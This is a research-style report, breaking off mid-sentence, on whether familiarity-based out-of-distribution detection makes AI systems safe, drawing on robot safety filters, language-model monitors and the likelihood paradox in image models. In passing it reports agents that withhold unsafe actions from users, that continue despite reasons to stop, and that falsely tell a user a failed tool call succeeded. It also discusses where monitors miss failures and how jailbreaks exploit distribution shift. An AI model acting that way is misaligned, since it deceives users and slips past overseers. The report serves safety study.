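# When familiar inputs are not safe: the limits of likelihood-based caution in AI systems

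## The argument that an AI system is safe while its inputs are familiar

Engineers train a machine-learning system by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples, and then use it on new inputs. It usually does well on inputs that resemble the examples, but its behaviour on other inputs is much harder to predict. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the field of research on telling these two kinds of input apart. Many safety proposals build on it with the same reasoning, which this report calls the familiarity argument: a system is safe as long as it receives only inputs, and takes only actions, that were common in its training data. The argument leads to a simple design in which every input is scored for familiarity. The system runs while the score is high, and stops, falls back on some harmless routine or calls a person when the score drops.

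### A robot that lifts parcels

Take a robot that lifts parcels off a belt in a warehouse. Its engineers trained it on many thousands of parcels, whose weights average 2 kg with a standard deviation of 0.5 kg. Statisticians treat such examples as random draws from a probability distribution, the *training distribution*. Nobody sees that distribution, only the parcels that came out of it, so the engineers approximate it with a *density model*: a model that they fit to the data and that assigns each possible input a probability density (here, probability per kilogram). For weights, a bell curve might do:

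$$p(w) = \frac{1}{0.5\sqrt{2\pi}}\; e^{-\frac{(w-2)^2}{2 \times 0.5^2}}$$

An input's *likelihood* is the density that the model assigns to it. A 2 kg parcel has a likelihood of about 0.80, a 3 kg parcel 0.11, and a 5 kg parcel roughly 0.00000001. These are the model's scores, not true frequencies, and a different curve would score the same parcels differently.

To act on the score, the engineers need a *threshold*, and a common way to choose one is to decide how many false alarms to accept. If the robot may stop for one ordinary parcel in a hundred, the threshold is a density of 0.029, and the robot handles everything between about 0.7 kg and 3.3 kg by itself. A parcel that scores above the threshold counts as *familiar*, while one that scores below it stops the arm and summons a member of staff. This test is an *OOD detector*, designed to flag inputs that did not come from the training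 distribution. It wrongly flags one ordinary parcel in a hundred, and it misses a new kind of parcel that happens to weigh 2 kg. A familiar parcel is also not necessarily safe, since a 2 kg parcel with a leaking battery inside gets the highest score the model can give.

Something like this division of labour already exists. In May 2025 Amazon introduced Vulcan, a warehouse robot that can pick and stow about 75% of the types of item the company stores. It can also identify an item it cannot move and signal for a worker to take over.

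Real detectors work on images, text or sensor readings with thousands of dimensions, and density is one of several things they can measure. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a standard survey, sorts the methods into families. Some measure a classifier's confidence in its answer. Others measure the distance from a new input to the training examples, or train a network to compress and rebuild the training data and then measure how badly it rebuilds the new input. Density methods assume that out-of-distribution inputs will lie where the model's density is low, an assumption stated in another survey, *Large Language Models for Anomaly and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024).

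### Why mistakes should gather where data is thin

The reason to expect unfamiliar inputs to be the dangerous ones is that a learner has least to go on where it has few examples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves this for one kind of mistake. It treats the first stage of training a language model as density estimation over text, and derives a lower bound on how often the resulting model must produce falsehoods. For example, no pattern links a person to a birthday, so the model can learn a birthday only from text that states it. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong, even if the training data contains no errors. The bound draws on Good and Turing's result that the share of items seen only once in a sample estimates the chance that the next draw will be something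 new. The bound does not apply to a model that always answers "I don't know", which is the reason for asking for caution.

Experiments mostly support this argument. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) found that language models are much less accurate on the rarest words than on the most frequent ones, though they stay above chance even for words that occur once. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment by McCoy and colleagues in which GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words, although the decoding rule was the same. GPT-4 is several generations old, and model size also affects performance on rare tasks. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) mixed two artificial tasks into training text at controlled frequencies, using models from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, and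 found that the larger models learned rare tasks that the smaller ones never did. Rarity therefore predicts error, but how rare an input must be before errors become likely depends on the model.

The same thing happens to agents, which are systems that carry out tasks through software tools. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) exposed language-model agents to ordinary faults in their digital environments, with no attacker involved. Some of the agents' responses did as much harm as a successful attack, and the agents did not tell the user about half of the unsafe behaviour.

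### Plaut's case for caution

The fullest current statement of the argument is *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a February 2026 research agenda by Benjamin Plaut of UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. It starts from the hope that the system did nothing bad in training: "otherwise, why was it deployed?" If the system then does something bad in use, Plaut argues, the likely cause is a difference between the conditions of training and use, which researchers call distribution shift. His real-world examples include a pneumonia detector that did worse on X-rays from hospitals other than the one that supplied its training images, and a self-driving car that hit a pedestrian partly because it could not identify someone crossing away from a crosswalk.

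The agenda applies the idea of distribution shift quite broadly. If an agent behaves well only while people watch it, a shift occurs when they stop watching. A jailbreak, a prompt written to get a model past its refusals, also counts as a shift, though an adversarial one.

Plaut concedes some exceptions. Some faults were present in training, but testers missed them because the faults were rare or the testing was thin. Developers noticed others and decided to accept them. Agents that behave safely alone can cause harm together, and privacy problems have little to do with distribution shift. The first two exceptions are awkward for the familiarity argument because the bad behaviour is already in the training environment, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs would not be expected to flag it.

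Plaut thinks better training cannot make caution unnecessary. Training cannot cover every situation, and new ones keep arising after it ends. A system also cannot always generalise correctly, because the training data sometimes do not determine the right answer. Plaut gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on a counter that held only mugs and ingredients. In use, a vase stands in the way. Breaking it could be good, bad or neutral, and the training data are consistent with all three. Someone has to supply the missing information. Constant human supervision would do this, but there are too few people, and they are often too slow. The agent should therefore detect when a situation is unfamiliar, ask for help, and do nothing or follow a safe fallback routine until help arrives.

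*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives a mathematical version of the argument. It points out that an agent that learns only by trying things has no good strategy when an untried action might lead to paradise or disaster. The paper's agent can instead ask a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of the payoffs is the chance of surviving the whole run. A 99.9% chance per step leaves about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand steps.

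The agent also needs a way to carry what it has learned from one input over to the next, and for this the paper assumes *local generalization*. Write $\pi^m$ for the mentor's policy (a policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions) and $\mu_t(x,y)$ for the payoff of action $y$ on input $x$ at time $t$. Then for some constant $L$,

$$|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

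This inequality formalizes the familiarity argument. Doing on input $x$ what the mentor did on input $x'$ changes the payoff by an amount that shrinks as the two inputs get closer.

Even with this assumption, the first result is negative. In general, an agent either keeps querying the mentor at a constant rate or is nearly certain, in the worst case, to cause a catastrophe. The positive result requires the mentor's policy to come from a class that a learner could master in an ordinary setting, where mistakes are recoverable. The query rate and the agent's shortfall against the mentor then both go to zero over time. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that must also earn reward in a world that their actions permanently change. Its bound on the total shortfall grows with the number of steps $T$ as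 $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, after a million steps the bound on the average shortfall per step falls to about 3% of its initial value with one dimension, but only to 53% with ten.

The algorithm also needs exact distances between situations, which Plaut calls unrealistic. Whether local generalization holds depends heavily on how one encodes the situations. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray are close in size, but if the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, local generalization fails unless the encoding captures the jump.

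### From noticing to stopping

Detecting a reason to stop helps only if the system acts on it. *AgentAbstain* (2026) gave language-model agents tasks in which a reason to stop appears partway through, such as a broken tool or conflicting evidence. The agents stopped as they should in 62.6% of 1,637 runs. In 27.6%, the reason appeared in the agent's tool results but the agent continued anyway, while in 8.6% the agent never encountered it. Instructions help somewhat. In an experiment that Plaut supervised, a prompt told agents to quit whenever they could not rule out bad consequences. Across 144 tasks and 12 models, the average safety score rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by 0.03. The experiment had no comparison prompt that merely urged safety, so the option to quit may not account for all of the improvement.

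A system that asks for help with unfamiliar inputs needs people available to answer. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes how its driverless taxis send requests for information to remote staff, who reply with advice that the driving system can use or reject. In February 2026, about 70 staff were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. This works while requests arrive independently, but unfamiliar events tend to affect many systems at once, so the people on call get many requests together. This happened during a power outage in December 2025. According to a Waymo statement reproduced by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals in a day, but a spike in their requests for confirmation created a backlog that delayed some replies.

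A further objection is that a system with bad aims would not ask for help. Plaut accepts this. In the agenda, caution is part of training and is meant to keep the agent uncertain about its objective, so that it has a reason to ask. It is not meant to catch a hostile system after release.

### Familiarity as a filter for language models

Others do use familiarity as a monitor after release. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) pairs out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors, which flag unfamiliar inputs, with a guard model, a classifier trained on labelled examples of safe and unsafe conversations. In the training data, every call to an outside tool succeeds and counts as safe. When a call fails in one test and the assistant tells the user it worked, the guard model misses the problem, but the OOD detector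 flags the error as new. Across seven kinds of failure left out of the training data, adding two OOD detectors raised the share caught from 39% to 45%, a bigger gain than from a guard model with 20 times as many parameters, though more than half still got through. This use of familiarity is modest, because unfamiliar conversations raise an alarm but the guard model still checks familiar ones.

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) does not use a guard model. Its system represents about 40,000 acceptable prompts as points in space and flags any new text whose position relative to its neighbours is unusual. It uses no harmful examples in training. On one test set of offensive language, at a setting that catches 95% of the harmful texts, it wrongly flags 2.0% of safe ones, compared with 75.2% for the best rival. The paper argues that adversarial prompts are out-of-distribution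 "by definition", since they must depart from natural language to work. This is the boldest current form of the familiarity argument, because it relies on familiarity alone to judge whether a prompt is safe.

### What the argument needs

To get from "this is familiar" to "this is safe" takes four premises.

1. *Measurement*: the score tracks resemblance to the training data.
2. *Harmlessness*: what was common in the data was harmless.
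3. *Persistence*: staying familiar now leaves a way to stay familiar later.
4. *No selection*: nobody, neither an attacker nor the system's own optimiser, picks inputs or actions because they pass the test.

Plaut's question about deployment supports only the harmlessness premise, and the faults that testers missed or developers accepted are gaps in that premise. Ganguly and colleagues satisfy the premise by manually keeping harmful text out of the reference set, which is feasible for 40,000 prompts but much less so for the billions of pages used to train a language model. They also claim that every successful adversarial prompt has to look unfamiliar, which would make the fourth premise unnecessary however long an attacker searches. Local generalization combines the first two premises by making closeness to a known input a guarantee about harm. The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so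 an agent that learns from a careless mentor ends up about as careless.

Persistence is easy to overlook because a detector judges one moment at a time. The parcel robot might place each familiar parcel on a stack in a familiar way until the stack is higher than any in its training data. No single step would look wrong, but every available move would then be unfamiliar, including stopping with a parcel in mid-air.

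### Three meanings of "typical"

The word "typical" makes these premises look safer than they are, because it can mean common in the data, assigned high probability density by the model, or normal by human standards.

When a model fits badly, its density does not match how often inputs occur. Suppose half the parcels are envelopes of 0.2 kg and half are boxes of 4 kg. A single bell curve with the same mean and spread peaks at 2.1 kg, so the most "typical" parcel under the model is one the warehouse has never handled. The density is 0.21 at that weight and 0.13 at the two real weights. In high dimensions, frequency and density can differ even when the model is exactly right, because the typical set, the region where nearly all samples fall, can exclude the points of highest density.

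What is common in a model's training data can differ from what people consider normal. To measure false alarms, Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, which made them out-of-distribution for the monitors but still ordinary to Swahili speakers. Conversely, if the parcel robot learned from recordings of a night shift that threw boxes marked "fragile", throwing them would be common in its data and score high in any decent density model, but customers would still object. A high density score shows only that the model assigns the behaviour high density. Concluding that the behaviour is common in the data requires the measurement premise, and concluding from this that customers would accept it requires the harmlessness premise.

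## A simulated robot held to the states in its training data

Persistence matters most for machines, such as robots, whose actions determine what they encounter next. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for keeping a simulated robot in familiar states throughout its run, not only at its next step.

At each moment the robot is in a *state*, which might consist of its position, joint angles and speeds. It takes an action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and the laws of motion determine its next state, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$. The engineers do not know $f$, so they train a model on recorded states and actions to predict the next state. A planner then tries many actions in the model and executes the one with the best predicted result. This search also finds actions whose results the model most overestimates, a problem that Kang and colleagues call model exploitation.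 The obvious remedy is to restrict the planner to state-action pairs whose density in the training data, $P(s,a)$, is at least some threshold $c$.

### How a step-by-step test leads into a dead end

Suppose the robot can take one of two paths, each three steps long. The steps on path A have densities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.01, while every step on path B has a density of 0.3. The engineers want every step the robot takes to have a density above 0.2. Both paths meet this threshold at the first step, and a greedy rule that prefers the more familiar action chooses path A. The second step also meets the threshold, but at the third the only action left has a density of 0.01, and the robot cannot go back.

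Looking further ahead does not solve the problem in general. Kang and colleagues construct a game in which a planner fails however many steps it looks ahead, even if it knows the densities and the laws of motion exactly. In the version for a three-step look-ahead, a player starts at position 0 on a line and earns reward for moving right. In the recordings, some players walked left to −3 and stood still there. Others walked right to 3 and then took one of, say, a hundred actions at random. Each step of either walk has a density of 1/8, and so does standing still at −3. At position 3, the same 1/8 is spread over a hundred actions, which leaves 0.00125 for each. The planner finds three rightward steps that all pass at 1/8, so it moves right. From position 1 onwards, the recordings contain only rightward moves, which lead to position 3, where every action is unfamiliar. If the planner had gone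 left, it could have stood still at −3 forever, with a density of 1/8 at every step.

A longer look-ahead would avoid this trap, but it takes more computing time and lets the model's errors accumulate. Kang and colleagues note that planners of this type typically look 10 or 20 steps ahead, about 1/150 of the full length of a task.

### One score for the worst moment ahead

The solution borrows from control theory, where a *control Lyapunov function* gives each state an "energy" such that some available action always keeps the energy from rising. A system that starts at low energy can therefore stay there. Kang and colleagues use unfamiliarity in place of energy, measured as $-\log P$, so that a density of 0.3 scores 1.20 and a density of 0.01 scores 4.61. A *Lyapunov density model* is a continuous function $G(s,a)$ that meets two conditions:

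1. For every $(s_t,a_t)$ there is a next action $a_{t+1}$ with $G(s_t,a_t) \ge G(f(s_t,a_t),\,a_{t+1})$.
2. For every $(s_t,a_t)$, $G(s_t,a_t) \ge -\log P(s_t,a_t)$.

The first condition means that after every action, the robot can take another with a score no higher. The second means that $G$ is always at least as high as the unfamiliarity of the present step. The paper's main theorem follows from these two conditions. If the robot takes only actions with $G(s,a) \le -\log c$, the first condition ensures that it always has another such action available, and the second ensures that each of these actions has a density of at least $c$. The robot can therefore stay at or above the threshold forever.

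Many functions could meet both conditions. The most useful is the one that forbids the least, and it has a closed form:

$$G(s_0,a_0) = \min_{a_1,a_2,\ldots}\; \max_{t\ge 0}\; -\log P(s_t,a_t)$$

The method scores each possible future by its least familiar moment, then picks the future with the lowest score. Path A scores 4.61 and path B scores 1.20. A likelihood threshold of 0.2 corresponds to a maximum score of 1.61, so the robot is not allowed to take even the first step of path A.

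Nobody can check every future one by one, so the method computes $G$ by repeating an update called a backup:

$$\mathcal{T}G(s,a) = \max\{-\log P(s,a),\; \min_{a'} \gamma\, G(f(s,a),a')\}$$

The computation starts with $G = -\log P$, and each round passes high scores back by one step. With the discount $\gamma$ set to 1, the first round raises the score of path A's second step from 0.92 to 4.61, and the second round does the same for its first step. Setting $\gamma$ slightly below 1 makes the mathematics easier, but it also reduces the effect of distant low-density steps. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a step with density 0.01 that lies twenty steps ahead contributes a score of only 0.56, well below the limit of 1.61.

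The theorem does not guarantee that a robot in a familiar state can stay among familiar states. Whether it can depends partly on how actions were chosen when the data was collected. Kang and colleagues show this with a simple system that spirals away from its centre unless something steers it back. In one dataset, the recorded actions were random and averaged zero. The familiar, high-density region was large, but the system could remain there only if it started in a tiny part of it. From anywhere else, it would eventually leave, whatever actions it took. In another dataset, a controller had been steering the system towards the centre, and the system could remain in the high-density region from most starting points within it.

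### When the robot has to learn the score

In practice the engineers know neither $P$ nor $f$, so they train one neural network to estimate the density, a second to estimate $G$ and a third to propose the action with the lowest $G$. Any error in the density estimate carries over into $G$. The backup adds errors of its own, for which the paper proves a bound. After $K$ rounds, the learned function $\hat G_K$ differs from its target $\hat G^\star$, on average over the training data, by at most

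$$\frac{R\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^K\,\|E-\hat G^\star\|_\infty$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest average fitting error in any one round, and $E$ is the estimated $-\log P$ from which the computation starts. With a discount below 1, the second term vanishes as the rounds go on. The first term does not, and it contains $R$, which the paper calls *recoverability*:

$$R = \sup \frac{P(s_T,a_T)}{P(s_0,a_0)}$$

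The supremum runs over all paths that start from a pair with nonzero density, so $R$ is the largest factor by which density can rise along a path. Kang and colleagues explain that when $R$ is small, a robot that enters an unfamiliar region has little chance of returning to a familiar one.

Under this definition, the bound oddly gets worse as recovery gets easier. Judging from the proof, the ratio seems to be upside down. The proof takes an error at a later point on the path, weighted by the density of the starting point, and replaces that weight with $R$ times the density of the later point. This step requires a limit on how far density can *fall*, and the paper also describes the one-step version of $R$ as a measure of how much density can decrease. The term makes sense as a measure of decrease, because if familiar actions lead to rare places, the learner has few examples of the places that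 determine the score.

The bound can also be very loose. If $R$ is 10, the fitting error 0.01 and the discount 0.99, the first term allows an error of 10 in the logarithm of the density, or a factor of about 22,000 in the density itself. Even without fitting error, discounting weakens the guarantee over time. A guaranteed density of 0.2 at the start falls to 0.012 after a hundred steps. The paper gives a separate bound without discounting for systems that settle down after a limited time.

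### The hopper, the lander and the virtual patient

Kang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks: making a one-legged robot hop to a target position, landing a spacecraft on a chosen pad, and giving a virtual patient insulin to keep blood glucose near a set level. The recordings ranged from 1 million steps for the patient to 8.5 million for the hopper. The hopper and lander recordings came from expert controllers, with random noise added to their actions so that the data covered more situations.

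The experiment compared four planners. One used the Lyapunov density model, another used a plain density threshold, a third rejected actions on which five separately trained prediction models disagreed, and the last had no constraint. Each ran five times with different random seeds. The unconstrained planner rarely succeeded. The density threshold and the five-model check did better, and the Lyapunov density model did best on all three tasks. This held both when each method used its best threshold and when the researchers added up performance across thresholds.

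However, the comparison favors the new method because every planner looked only one step ahead. The Lyapunov score already contains information about the distant future, which a density threshold with a one-step look-ahead lacks. The game on the line shows that a longer look-ahead can still fail, but the experiments do not show how often it would have failed on these tasks.

The hopper's behaviour depended heavily on the threshold. With a low threshold, it exploited errors in its prediction model and fell over, much as it did with no constraint. With a medium one, it hopped to its target. With a high one, it stood still, which was familiar but useless for the task. Whoever sets the threshold therefore has to decide how much familiarity to give up for the task.

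Kang and colleagues acknowledge that being in-distribution "does not necessarily guarantee" accurate predictions, which is one limit on what these results show about safety. They adopt the condition because it is simple and widely used. A prediction model can be wrong about a common situation if, for example, the situation is complicated or the recordings leave out something important. The theorem guarantees that the robot stays where the data are dense, but not that the model is accurate there.

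The researchers also acknowledge that they had no clear way to tell whether a run had gone out of distribution. They counted failures instead, such as the hopper falling over or the patient's glucose reaching a dangerous level, on the grounds that their data were concentrated in non-failing states. The experiment therefore relied on the harmlessness premise, which was true of these datasets.

According to an appendix, they also manually overwrote the density scores of the points where hopper and lander runs had ended early, setting them three standard deviations below the lowest score in the dataset. Their stated reason was to make training more robust. The change also strengthened the premise, because it put human knowledge about which states were bad into the "familiarity" score for these two tasks.

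### An illustration: data full of falls

Suppose the same method is applied to worse data, recorded while an early, clumsy controller ran the hopper, and nobody has adjusted the scores. In this invented example, the robot lies still on the floor in 600 of 1,000 recorded steps, tips over from an upright position in 250, and hops properly in 50. The other 100 are scattered among many rarer movements.

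| What the robot does | Density | Least familiar moment ahead | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies still | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Tips over, then lies still | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Hops | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The engineers again choose a threshold of 0.2, which allows scores up to 1.61. An upright robot is therefore allowed to tip over but not to hop. Once on the floor, it can lie there forever at a density of 0.60. The theorem still holds, since the robot never does anything with a density below 0.25.

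The long view makes this problem worse because it favours states that are easy to stay in, and few are easier than lying on the floor. The number of falls would also no longer measure how often the robot leaves its training distribution, because the runs that end in a fall are the most familiar ones. Marking falls as low-density by hand would fix this example, but only because someone already knew that falling was bad. Robots that learn by copying people face a milder form of the same problem whenever some of the demonstrations are bad.

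### What later robot work kept and changed

Much of the later work extends the idea from simple lists of positions and speeds to camera images. *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (2023) learns a filter that corrects a robot's actions when they would lead to unfamiliar observations, and tests it on simulated navigation and driving. But the paper says that the extended method has no guarantee of control invariance, the property that lets a robot remain in the permitted set forever. Sun and Song (2025), in *Latent Policy Barrier*, steer a robot arm back towards the states in expert demonstrations. They train the arm's policy only on expert data, but train the model that predicts the results of its actions on clumsier attempts as well, so that model's training data includes some of the region the arm is supposed to avoid.

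A filter that plans with a learned model can also mispredict the future. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) point out in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* that such filters can confidently classify a risky, unfamiliar situation as safe. Their filter steers a robot arm away from known failures and from situations where the model's predictions are uncertain. *When World Models Lie* (2026) goes further by comparing each prediction with what the robot then observes and making the filter more cautious when the two differ.

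The purpose of the method has also shifted. Kang and colleagues aim to keep a learned controller reliable, which they distinguish from the aim of research on physical safety constraints. *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (2026), which builds directly on their model, describes it as one that "formalizes safety as density-based monotonicity". That description depends on the harmlessness premise, which the original theorem does not supply. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) avoids the issue by keeping the long-term reasoning but replacing density with a classifier trained to recognise failures. Someone must then define failure in advance, which density methods are meant to avoid.

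### False alarms on harmless novelty

Other researchers leave the robot's choices alone and build a *runtime monitor*, which watches the robot and raises an alarm when it seems about to fail. Tests on robots show that an out-of-distribution detector, which flags unfamiliar situations, is not enough for this, because robots often cope with such situations.

Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, tested monitors on simulated robots that close a box. When the boxes had unfamiliar sizes, the robots still succeeded 41% of the time. Three detectors that compared the robots' observations with those from earlier successful runs raised an alarm in every one of these successes. Agia's own detector measures disagreement between consecutive plans rather than familiarity. The robots plan several actions at a time and replan before finishing them, so consecutive plans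 overlap, and a large disagreement between the overlapping parts suggests trouble. On the unfamiliar boxes, this detector caught 99% of failures and raised no alarm in 93% of successes.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) combines both kinds of evidence in a monitor called FIPER. FIPER measures how unfamiliar the robot's recent observations are. It also samples many possible actions from the policy for the same situation and measures how widely they vary. It raises an alarm only when both measures are high over a short period. The researchers set the alarm thresholds using only successful runs, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real one.

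Across five tasks, FIPER caught 91% of failures but also stopped 35% of successful runs. A different way of setting the limits reduced these false alarms to 16%, but caught only 72% of failures. When either sign was enough to raise an alarm, instead of requiring both signs, FIPER caught every failure but stopped 95% of successful runs, which is hardly better than a permanent alarm. FIPER also has a mathematical bound on false alarms, but it covers only successful runs in familiar conditions and does not apply to the setting that produced the 91%.

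*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) completely separates detecting an anomaly from deciding whether it matters. Its monitor, FIDeL, first compares camera images with stored demonstrations and marks the parts that look unusual. A vision-language model, which can interpret images and text together, then receives the marked image, a normal image and a description of the task. It classifies the anomaly as one that matters, such as a spilled cup, or one that doesn't, such as someone walking past in the background.

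To test FIDeL, the researchers recorded ten household and industrial tasks with both harmless oddities and real failures, and added a soldering task that a robot performed autonomously. On the soldering task, the share of normal moments that the first stage correctly left alone fell by 23 percentage points when harmless oddities counted as normal. With the second stage added, FIDeL caught 85.8% of failures and left 74.8% of normal moments alone, though the second stage also dismissed a few real failures. The second stage assesses harm using the task description and the vision-language model's prior knowledge, neither of which measures familiarity.

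All these monitors need a threshold, and a threshold set in one place may not work in another. New conditions can therefore cause errors in the monitor as well as the robot. *SAFECAST* (2026) found that failure detectors for robots that follow spoken or written instructions become unreliable when the scenery or the wording changes.

### Failures that look familiar

The opposite mistake is to miss a failure because nothing looks unusual. Agia's indecision detector caught only 44% of failures in which the robot smoothly did the wrong thing, such as putting an object in the wrong place. Adding a vision-language model that monitored the robot's progress raised this to 93%. Rolland and colleagues report a similar weakness in FIDeL. If a robot must press buttons in a certain order, every image can look normal even when it presses them in the wrong order.

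Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, tested monitors on four surgical training tasks with 20 types of failure. Their own monitor checks whether the next image is consistent with the robot's recent observations and the latest commands sent to its arm. Using images from the robot's wrist camera, it caught 95.6% of failures, compared with 61.9% for a detector that measured how unusual each observation was. Both raised false alarms in 2.5% of successful runs.

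The clearest difference came when the camera froze and kept sending the same ordinary image. The single-observation detector detected this failure in one of ten runs, and the new monitor detected it in nine. Without information about the robot's commands, the new monitor detected it in only two. The image and the command to move were both familiar, but the failure showed in the mismatch between them, because the image stayed the same when the arm should have moved. The false-alarm figure is less informative because all 80 successful runs were free of deliberate disturbances, so the test does not show how the monitor would respond to harmless novelty.

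## An image model that rates unfamiliar pictures as more likely than its training pictures

A planner that seeks high density scores keeps a robot among familiar states only if the scores are right. Density models handle short lists of numbers fairly well, such as the few positions and speeds that described the hopper and the lander, but pictures are much harder. A density model fitted to one collection of pictures can give higher likelihood to pictures of something else entirely, which researchers call the *likelihood paradox*. This breaks the measurement premise, because a monitor that flags only drops in likelihood would let the unfamiliar pictures through.

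### House numbers that outscore photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether a density model could screen out unfamiliar images before they reach a classifier. Their main model was Glow, a *normalizing flow*. A flow uses an invertible function $f$ to turn an image $x$ into a list of equally many numbers, $f(x)$, and training adjusts $f$ until these lists look like draws from a simple distribution $p_Z$, normally a standard Gaussian. The likelihood of an image is then

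$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The last term, the volume term, corrects for how much $f$ stretches or squeezes the space around $x$.

The researchers trained one Glow model on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos of animals and vehicles, and scored it on SVHN, a set of photos of house numbers. They trained another on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, and scored it on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The scores are in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower score means a higher likelihood.

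| Images scored | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| Held-out images of the same kind | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| House numbers / handwritten digits | 2.389 | 1.833 |
| A single flat colour (grey / black) | 0.589 | 0.339 |
| Random noise | 15.773 | 8.686 |

The model scores the house numbers about one bit per dimension higher than the photographs. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 dimensions, so the total gap to the held-out photographs is about 3,300 bits. Averaged on a log scale, the model's density is about $10^{994}$ times higher at a house number than at a photograph. A few odd images could not have caused this, since the house-number scores are higher as a whole.

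The same thing happened on both pairs of datasets with PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, and with a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image to a short code and rebuilds it. A Glow trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, also rated house numbers as more likely than faces. One trained on ImageNet, a large and varied set of photographs, gave much higher likelihood to house numbers than to ImageNet pictures, and modestly higher likelihood to CIFAR-10. Averaging five separately trained Glows did not help, and stopping training early would not have helped either, because house numbers had the higher likelihood throughout. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, later found the same thing in diffusion models, which many modern image generators use.

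The reverse pairings work as expected. A Glow trained on house numbers gives CIFAR-10 photographs lower likelihood, and one trained on digits gives clothes lower likelihood. The failure occurs when the training pictures are complicated and the unfamiliar ones are simple. Random noise, which is as complicated as an image can be, gets a very low likelihood, so an alarm for low likelihood would catch it. A flat grey frame, such as a broken camera might send, gets the highest likelihood in the table.

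A model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns high density to pictures of house numbers but never generates pictures that look like them. Any explanation of the high density also has to account for this.

### Where samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian fall

High density without samples is normal in high dimensions. Take a standard Gaussian with $d = 3{,}072$ dimensions, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has. Its log density at a point $x$ is

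$$\log p(x) = -\frac{d}{2}\log 2\pi - \frac{1}{2}\|x\|^2$$

Only the last term varies, and it is zero at the centre. For a random sample, $\|x\|^2$ is a sum of 3,072 squared values that average 1 each, so it is close to 3,072, and half of that is 1,536. The log density is therefore about 1,536 nats higher at the centre than at a typical sample (a nat is the unit of the natural logarithm, about 1.44 bits), which makes the density about $10^{667}$ times higher.

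Yet samples almost never fall near the centre. Their typical distance from it is $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55.4, and nearly all lie between 53 and 58. The chance that a sample falls within half the typical distance is less than 1 in $10^{424}$. This is because probability is density multiplied by volume, and the volume of a thin shell at distance $r$ grows as $r^{3071}$, so there is almost no volume near the centre.

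The thin shell that holds nearly all the samples is the Gaussian's typical set. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) use Shannon's general definition of this set in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. A distribution's typical set contains the points whose $-\log p(x)$ is within a small margin $\epsilon$ of the distribution's entropy, which is the average of $-\log p(x)$ over its samples. A point can therefore fall outside the set because its density is too high or too low. They conjecture that images of house numbers lie in a region like the Gaussian's centre, with high density but so little volume that the model never draws a sample from it.

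This would explain why the model does not generate house numbers, but not why house numbers in particular end up in such a region.

### Why simple pictures score so high

The first proposed explanation was low variance. The house numbers (SVHN) have roughly the same average colour as the photographs (CIFAR-10), but their pixels vary less. Summed over the 1,024 pixels, the variances of the three colour channels are 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10, and 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN. Nalisnick and colleagues write that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. If a one-dimensional Gaussian model perfectly describes data with a standard deviation of 1, new data with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.5 will score 0.375 nats higher on average, because they stay closer to the peak. The difference adds up to 1,152 nats over 3,072 independent dimensions.

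The paper derives a similar result for a restricted type of flow whose volume term is the same for every image. Using a second-order approximation, it finds that the average log-likelihood of house numbers exceeds that of photographs by about

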